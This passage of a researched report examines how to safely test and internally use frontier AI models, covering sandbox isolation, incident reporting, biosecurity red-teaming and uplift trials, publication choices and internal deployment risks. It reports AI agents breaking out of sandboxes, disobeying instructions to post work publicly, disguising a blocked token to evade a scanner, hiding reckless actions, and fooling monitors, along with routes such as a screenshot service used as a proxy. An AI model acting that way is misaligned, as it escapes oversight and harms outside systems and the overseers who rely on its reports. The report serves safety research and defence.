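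Contact between runs also makes the measurement unreliable. A later run may succeed with a method that an earlier agent found. On 19 July, agents took control of test connections that other agents were using. Testers should suspect contact when an agent mentions other agents, uses a password it could not have found, or solves in minutes a task that took earlier runs hours.

### Agreeing who is told, and when

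Testers, developers and outside victims may all need to act on the same incident, so it helps to know whom to call before one happens. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident notification, along with any request for internet access or lowered safeguards. AISI found the out-of-scope actions on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI had already stopped its own tests, but another tester could have run the same model in a similar set-up during those six days.

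A workable agreement might require the tester to stop the run first, then tell the developer and any affected organisation the same day, and warn other testers of that model as soon as the basic facts are clear. It should also settle how to share evidence, because transcripts can contain stolen passwords and working attacks. Irregular recommends preparing a procedure in advance for sharing transcripts.

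The testing organisation needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to end the test. OpenAI's plan includes clearer rules on who may pause activity, isolate systems, arrange notification and approve a restart. Restarting a test needs as much care as pausing it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The arrangement has failed if responders who see an alert have to ask whether they may act, or if the victim learns of the attack from someone other than the tester.

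### Reviewing the logs afterwards

Live monitors miss things, so testers also need to read the records after the campaign. Anthropic admits that it had generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts. A sample can easily miss rare events. A random 1% sample of the runs in Anthropic's July review would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six break-ins, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Testers can use software to screen every transcript and flag the doubtful ones for human review.

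The review should also look for near misses, which give developers a chance to repair weaknesses before they cause harm. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found no run in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used without compromising outside resources, and it is fixing them. AISI is also reviewing its past evaluations.

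Testers should store logs where agents can't alter them, and treat any gap in the logs as a warning. If an outsider reports an intrusion that the logs had already recorded, that is the clearest sign that the testers' review of the logs has failed.

### What a sealed test misses

Isolation makes a test less like a real attack. Criminals use the internet to look up flaws, rent servers and find leaked passwords, and Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without it. For example, Irregular tests whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a production database, a task that includes researching the company first. If a model fails such a test offline, an attacker with the same model and an internet connection might still succeed.

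The choice isn't only between a sealed room and the open internet. The ratings below are judgements about typical set-ups.

| Connection | What the test can measure | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Skill with the tools supplied | Flaws in the sandbox |
| Saved copies of software and web pages | The same, plus research in chosen sources | Flaws in the service that supplies the copies |
| A person fetches pages on request | What the model would look for, though slowly | Requests that a tired person approves |
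| A list of approved live sites | Use of those services | Approved sites that pass requests on to others |
| Open internet | Nearly everything an attacker could do online | Any site at all |

Restricting an agent to approved sites is less safe than it seems, because the agent may be able to reach other sites through them. OpenAI found that in July one of its agents used a public website-screenshot service to run a small program, fetch data from Hugging Face and return the result as a picture, which the agent then decoded. A list of approved sites that included the screenshot service would in effect have allowed much of the web.

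Using saved copies of web pages instead of live browsing lowered gpt-oss's scores only slightly in tests of hacking skill, but a stronger model may make better use of live access. Testers can estimate how much an offline test understates a model's ability by adding a few closely watched runs with internet access. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks offline and the tester allows 20 online runs. The margin of error on the online score would be about 22 points, so 20 runs can reveal a large benefit from internet access but can't rule out a modest one.

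At AISI's rate of 8%, those 20 runs would also have an 82% chance of at least one unsanctioned action, or about 15% with a monitor that stops nine in ten. If that is too high, the developer can keep the test sealed and allow for the ability it fails to measure. With a safety limit of 50%, for example, the developer might treat an offline score of 45% as over the limit. Some models would then get stronger safeguards than they need, but that seems better than risking an attack on someone else's network to get a more precise score.

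### The December 2026 network test

Set-up errors can also make a model look stronger than it is. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

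GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the task was easier because no security team was watching the network and a set-up error had given the model extra access.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a success rate below about 78% would do that well less than 5% of the time. But the 78% figure applies only to runs with the head start. The extra access biases the results in the same direction every time, so another 100 runs with it would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Measuring how much the head start helped requires runs with the normal starting access.

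Because of the error, the time and cost estimates may well be too low for an attacker who has to gain that access first. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still valid if that model started with the same access. The most important finding, that the models discovered attack paths nobody had planted, doesn't depend on the exact success rate.

People outside the laboratory act on such results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's response that organisations must now reassess their resilience. That advice is sensible even if the true success rate is well below 100%, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a precise limit needs a more accurate result. Sandbox checks can help with this too, because a script that lists, before a run, what an agent can reach may reveal an unintended login as well as an open connection.

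## Red-teaming and tests that produce dangerous knowledge

A sandbox keeps an agent from acting on outside systems, but it gives little protection against dangerous text. A chatbot with no tools or network access can still describe how to spread a disease, and that description remains dangerous after the test ends. The risk then depends on what the model wrote, who has seen it and where the testers keep it.

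Every additional reader adds to that risk. If each person with access to a dangerous transcript has a 0.5% chance of leaking it within a year, through malice or carelessness, the chance of a leak is about 5% with ten readers and about 63% with 200. Unlike a runaway agent, which testers can shut down, a transcript can't be recalled once strangers have copied it.

### Experts, crowds and other models

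OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit unpublished, sensitive information about biological threats from a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Turner (2026) quotes the account at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

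Experts are valuable because they can tell a workable idea from nonsense. But two people using minimal prompts can't show what a patient attacker would get, and few people have the knowledge to do this work.

Crowds can try many more approaches than a few specialists can. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack language models and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people tested eight companies' models. Crowds find faults that specialists overlook, but an organiser can't vet thousands of strangers, so crowds are better suited to testing for insults, prejudice or leaks of personal data than for help with weapons.

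Testers can also use models to generate attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to grade the replies, and found tens of thousands of offensive ones. People have much less to read with this method, although they still have to check the flagged replies for false alarms. The testers also end up with a large archive of successful attacks that they have to protect.

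*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. The testers don't find out whether anyone could use the content, and they rarely check what a person could have found with a search engine instead. Biological and chemical testing has gone furthest in trying to answer those questions.

### From toxic molecules to question sets

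An early warning came from drug design. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that proposed new molecules and normally penalised them for predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on technology and weapons treaties, the researchers reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

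The researchers made none of the molecules, and a computer prediction is far from a weapon. They also withheld the list, but pointed out that deleting it would not remove the knowledge of how to produce it again. The figure is still cited, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* used it in a headline in 2026.

Tests of chatbots usually begin with written questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The sets vary in quality. Some resemble a science quiz, while the Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its classifiers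 off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little danger. Ho and Berg consider a high score ambiguous because written questions leave out most of the difficulties of real work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also examines how well these tests estimate actual risk.

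Testers can't cover every misuse, so they must prioritize. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with abilities that could lead to a pandemic. They would test for those abilities directly rather than work from a list of known pathogens, which can't include a threat that nobody has created yet.

### Comparing people with and without AI help

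A more direct test measures how much a model helps people with a task, which researchers call "uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. They also recommend testing the AI alone to find out whether the human contributes anything.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison with 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a task. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so U was about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

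The novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. Almost 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

Only one task showed no benefit from AI. It asked people to solve a virology design problem, and the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI might have helped most.

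The ratio should be reported with the underlying success rates. A model has a U of 5 whether it raises success from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000 or from 10% to 50%. Ho and Berg point out a related puzzle in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which set a threshold of five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and readers could not tell whether the scale went that high.

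### The 2025 laboratory trial

The 153-participant trial that CSIS cites as finding no significant benefit from AI took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use a chatbot.

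The participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, so U was about 0.8.

That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a typical benefit of 1.4 times, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

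Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks and found another explanation. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task. Many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes.

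The reanalysis makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. It doesn't establish that a new trial would find a large benefit, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have failed at the lab work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

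The blog Planned Obsolescence had earlier proposed a harder trial. Each novice would get $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory, and would have to find the method, buy the equipment and make a relatively harmless virus. The results would be more conclusive, but some participants would learn how to carry out the whole process.

### Making the tests safer

Hong and colleagues reduced that danger by making the tasks unconnected. Materials from one task did not feed into the next, so nobody took a project from beginning to end. The virus was also harmless, and the cells carried no human pathogens. Planned Obsolescence suggests a different compromise, in which novices work with a virus that causes at most mild, treatable symptoms and a trusted team does the most dangerous steps.

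When testers use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, they can't be sure what it measures. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well results on one task predict results on similar ones, and suggest a minimum R² of 0.25. That is a low standard for a decision about a possible pandemic, because a stand-in could meet it and still leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Keeping test questions private protects the validity of scores and limits the spread of dangerous knowledge. For one test, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so no model could have read them. Zhang and colleagues gave their question sets code names and kept most of the answers from the staff who ran the sessions.

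Limits on staff and storage matter most when the model has no safeguards. OpenAI held its exercise with the two pandemic experts in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, but participants could use them only on the study's own devices during supervised hours. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approved publication. The board was not fully independent, because two of the funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it.

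Deleting all records after a test would reduce the risk of a leak, but Rodriguez and colleagues needed the transcripts to find the models' bad advice. A sensible arrangement is to keep the records in restricted storage, log who opens them and set a date for deciding whether to destroy them.

### Attacks and test questions that escape

Attackers can reuse a published jailbreak with almost no effort. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that searched for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. They found the strings using open-weights models, and some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. They warned the companies before publishing the code. Companies could block the published strings, but anyone with the code could generate new ones.

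Test questions also leak. Some novices in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the sets posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. A model trained on the same web pages would have an advantage that no supervisor could see. Rodriguez and colleagues' article names the correct pieces of DNA for the 2025 assembly task. Naming them is harmless but makes the task less useful for testing future models.

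Many test designers put a "canary" in their files, a unique string that lets developers find those files and filter them out of training data. It works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer looks for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a failure of this kind of filtering. An early version of the model mentioned details of a fictional company that it had learned from published transcripts of Anthropic's experiment on deceptive models. Material about bad behaviour can therefore teach a model some of that behaviour, as well as make its test scores unreliable.

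### Harm to testers and the public

Red-teamers regularly ask models for violent, abusive and cruel content and read the answers. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about the content and encouraged them to avoid topics they found upsetting. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teaming to content moderation and conflict photography, and also to acting, because red-teamers have to play someone who wants to do harm. It suggests borrowing protective practices from those professions.

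Experts can also find a model's answers distressing, and their expertise may add to the distress because they understand what an answer would make possible. Walsroder Zeitung's *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen* reported in August 2026 that a chatbot's suggestions shocked the Stanford microbiologist David Relman so much that he had to go outside for air. A test plan can allow for this with short shifts and a right to drop a topic without giving a reason. It can also provide a colleague who has clearance to hear about the work, since secrecy otherwise leaves the tester with nobody to talk to.

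Some experiments affect people outside the testing team. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can change people's political views by covertly arguing against them for several weeks. Warning the participants would ruin the test, and nobody can know beforehand how far their opinions will move.

People can still agree to take part in such a study without learning its exact purpose. The researchers can explain the purpose afterwards, and can stop the study early if participants' opinions move too far.

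Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum for several months without its members' knowledge or consent. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. After the forum's moderators protested in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish, so the deception did not add to public knowledge.

### Tests that can break the law

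Possessing child abuse imagery is a crime in Britain and the United States, even if it is computer-generated. A tester who tests whether an image model will produce such material may therefore commit an offence if it does. Without permission, a developer can measure how often its model refuses such requests, but cannot safely check what the model produces when it doesn't refuse.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government promised to convene a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. American federal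 law has no comparable exemption for safety testing.

Nuclear weapons pose a different problem because the US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about weapon design from the moment it exists, even if nobody in government wrote it. An outside tester usually can't tell whether a model's answer is correct, and an expert with a security clearance who confirms it may reveal a secret. Anthropic addressed this by letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American stockpile, test Claude. The agency then helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear questions without sharing classified material.

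Outside researchers who try to jailbreak a company's model also risk having their accounts closed or being sued for breaching its terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. It also asks developers to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent review of disputed cases.

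One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers too. The proposal partly addresses this by judging people on their conduct, including whether they reported the flaw and avoided harming anyone. A company's promise can't override criminal law, so it would not protect someone who generated child abuse imagery. Protecting them would take legislation or a prosecutor's decision. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits and may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice.

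### Publishing or withholding the results

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could attract attention to what AI can do for a novice. They published it because withholding it would have left governments and biologists unprepared, but they left out any detail that could help someone carry out an attack. OpenAI released its two experts' overall verdict but withheld their specific findings, which it judged could draw attention to harmful ideas.

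Both decisions are reasonable, since the first concerned average scores and the second concerned possible new threats. But companies can also use secrecy to hide weak tests. Ho and Berg found that developers often left out details that could hardly help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores or who did the red-teaming. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, because a worrying result means more work and delay. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers where researchers file their plans before a trial, so that auditors can check the work without the method becoming public.

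Leaving out key details of a method, as some developers do to prevent misuse, may also protect less than it used to. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate specialised biology models from limited published information. SecureBio reports that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 78% and 107% across the test's tasks, in some cases outperforming the published tool. Withholding the code may therefore now offer very little protection if the paper describes the method.

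A strong reason to publish a flaw is so that somebody can fix it, but the developer can often fix it before the public hears of it. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. With the classifiers off, SecureBio found that the model refused only 2% of requests for help evading the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The model went on sale on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, without instructions for evading the checks.

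That sequence is a good model for flaws in a hosted product. It doesn't work when nobody can repair the problem, as with a new biological threat or an open-weights model that people have already downloaded. The table lists suggested ways to treat different results.

| What the test produced | Who needs the details | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and test design | Anyone who wants to check the test | Nearly everything except the questions and answers |
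| A way past a hosted model's safeguards | The developer, and rivals with the same flaw | The type of flaw, and the method if the fix holds |
| A way past an open-weights model's safeguards | The developer and people building defences | The type of flaw, but no working attack |
| A new idea for a biological threat | A few vetted specialists and a government body | That the test took place, and the overall verdict |
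| Illegal images or classified information | Authorised bodies only | Failure rates |

The developer should not decide alone which row a result belongs in. An outside evaluator or national institute that sees the full version can object if a company labels an embarrassing score as dangerous knowledge.

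## Using an unreleased model inside the company

Before a developer announces a new model, its staff use it to write and review code, design and run experiments, produce training data, and grade or monitor other models. At Anthropic, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company thinks this makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

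Delaney and colleagues say that internal models and their users can often reach training infrastructure, safety tests, weights, security controls and private code, which are among the things a developer most needs to protect. Some of that access is hard to avoid, since an agent can't repair a training run without permission to change it. Internal safeguards also tend to be weaker than those for customers, and some staff use helpful-only versions. The gap between internal and public models could grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors.

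### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. Before letting agents use it more broadly, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking its alignment, which it had not done with earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this check, during monitored internal use.

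A short review will often miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something alarming on average once in every 10,000 hours of agent work. In a one-day review with 100 agents, which covers 2,400 hours, the behaviour has about a 21% chance of appearing. In six weeks of use by 1,000 agents, which covers about a million hours, it would happen around 100 times. Internal use is therefore partly a test, run on real systems.

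According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff came to use the model "quite broadly", with greater affordances and less human involvement than earlier models. It was more reliable than its predecessors, but when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Early versions occasionally seemed to hide these measures. Nearly all the severe incidents involved those early versions.

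A more reliable model can be more dangerous if its reliability leads people to give it more access. For example, a model might fail once in 100 tasks on a practice machine, while its successor fails once in 1,000 tasks on a production system, where each failure does 50 times as much damage. The successor's expected damage per task would be five times higher.

### Misuse by staff and contractors

An employee with access to a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. The best-documented case of unauthorised access involved people outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to run models outside their work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests.

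In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a route that had let unauthorised people reach an unreleased model. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data. The case is good evidence that unauthorised people can reach an unreleased model, but weaker evidence about how often an insider would use one to do serious harm.

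A key that worked only for the contractors' assigned model would have limited the damage. Developers can limit employees' access in the same way, by giving helpful-only access to a few named people for a fixed period, logging what they do and looking for unusual patterns. The ordinary internal version can still refuse clearly harmful requests. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

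Background checks and confidential channels for reporting coercion also help, but they are unlikely to stop a trained foreign agent. Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 risk report that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders.

### Theft of the weights

Theft is a concern mainly because attackers have an incentive to steal the model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. An unreleased model may be an especially attractive target because competitors and foreign governments can't get its abilities any other way.

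Since April 2026, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 26% with 300 accounts and about 3% with 30. Anthropic also requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who controls one service can't simply pose as another. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers also count who can access the weights of retired models, since an old model can still be dangerous.

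The size of a model's weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits a second, the copy takes more than 18 days, and the cap still leaves room for over a million characters of text a second. The cap doesn't stop someone who can carry out a disk or raise the limit, so developers also need physical security and a rule that two people must approve any change to the limit.

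### Actions that nobody asked for

The strongest direct evidence is for unintended actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The company announced in May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

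In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack, but the contest's rules required submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it.

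In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security scanner blocked its login token, so the model disguised the token to get past it. The model explained this openly in its reasoning and in comments to the user. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judges one action at a time can miss what the steps do together.

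OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low-severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since.

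This is a good example of a company stopping, repairing and restarting, but the replay was an easy test because it used the kind of failure the safeguards were built to catch. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill in its computing environment. It did no damage only because it timed out. Asking the user to judge an alarm is also a weakness, since the user wants the task finished.

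The monitoring also had gaps. On the day OpenAI published its account, it found the credentials that tied its own tests to the break-in at Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that OpenAI had said less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was unmonitored, but that its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the tests tied to the break-in. If agents take ten million actions a day, 0.1% is 10,000 actions, which may include the most dangerous ones. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which capable models use tools.

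Monitors miss some bad behaviour. In an experiment by METR, they caught 52% of it on average without access to a model's reasoning and 80% with it. At 80%, a model that misbehaves three times has a 99% chance of being caught at least once, if the attempts are independent. That detection rate is high enough to reveal repeated misbehaviour but not to prevent a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database, which has a one-in-five chance of going unnoticed.

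Developers need to block irreversible actions through permissions and monitor the rest. Google has described software that checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Anthropic isolates only some of its internal agents, using sandboxes or blocking classifiers for the most autonomous ones. Isolating fewer agents saves work, but an agent that a person nominally supervises may still need containment because of what it can access.

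### Flaws passed on to later models

When a model writes training data, builds training tasks or grades another model's answers, its faults can pass to other models. Anthropic's alignment risk update for Mythos Preview considers several ways a model could cause this deliberately, such as by doing poor work on safety research, hiding backdoors in code to help a later misaligned model, or poisoning that model's training data. The October 2026 experiment in which Claude learned to get harmful training data past a screen makes poisoning more plausible, but the researchers had told it to try.

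A model can pass flaws to its successor by accident. If a model used as a grader gives high scores to confident wrong answers, the next model will learn to give them. Automated checks may miss such flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that the model Anthropic trained on 80 flawed environments was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. If a company used such a model to help develop its successor, the model could pass its tests and still damage the training run.

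Anthropic now has AI review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. People could hardly do this alone, because if agents propose 4,000 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, a company needs 125 full-time reviewers. It makes more sense to reserve human review for changes that could affect a later model or hide misconduct, such as changes to reward code, training data, monitors and access rights.

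Using the same model as writer and reviewer is risky because both copies may share a blind spot. A different model, preferably an older one with a longer track record, gives a more independent check, though it may miss what a more capable model has hidden. Developers should also record which model produced each piece of code and data. If they discover a fault in a model six months later, they can trace the work it produced instead of checking everything.

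### METR's assessment of four developers

In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR non-public information, including how they used the models. Most risk assessments look at one model just before its launch, whereas METR examined whole companies at a particular time. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) covers what internal agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether such an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

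METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. For the second question, METR relied mainly on real incidents, some of which the companies reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

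METR judged it plausible that these agents had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves without the company's knowledge or approval. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

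"Motive" here means only that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

Monitoring was the main reassurance. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The models of early 2026 could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a model's equivalent of those notes had to be in its written reasoning.

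That argument will weaken if models need to write down less of their reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite findings that OpenAI's newer Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. METR's judgement therefore applies to the agents of early 2026 and is weak evidence about those in use by December.

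The assessment had other limits. METR attacked the monitoring at only one of the four companies, and only part of the monitoring there. METR depended on the companies for facts about their internal practices, and its public report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. However, no company had the right to approve the report before publication.

OpenAI's experience in July fits both parts of the conclusion. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without the company understanding what they were doing, which comes close to a minimal rogue deployment, although it began in a test. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it found and stopped them. The weak point was the period before anyone actively investigated, which METR's reassurance doesn't cover.

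### Reports on internal use

Laws in California and New York and the European code of practice already call for some account of risks from internal use, but give developers wide discretion over its content. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the use is acceptably safe.

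The argument would cover means, motive and opportunity, separately for the model and for insiders. A company might argue that its model can't escape detection (means), shows no tendency to sabotage (motive) and has no access to the weights (opportunity). Arguments about means will fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity are most convincing when someone has recently tried to break the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is the hardest to measure, since a model may behave well only because it is being tested.

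If new evidence undermines the case, the company would have 14 days to submit another. It would also report every three months, because many small changes can add up to a large one. If a model is used internally for six weeks before its announcement, a report on day 14 would arrive a third of the way through that period. That schedule is reasonable for keeping a regulator informed but too slow as a safeguard, so the company still has to make its own decision before wide use begins.

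Under the proposal, a company has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. This test is sensible for the risk that an insider will seek help with a weapon, because the insider could use a public model instead. It works less well for sabotage, because a public model outside the company has no access to the company's training code.

Secrecy is the main practical difficulty. A full description of how a company watches its staff would help a dishonest employee, so Delaney and colleagues propose putting the material on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. Outside reviewers can partly make up for this secrecy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report that rated the risk of sabotage by two of its models as very low but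 not negligible.

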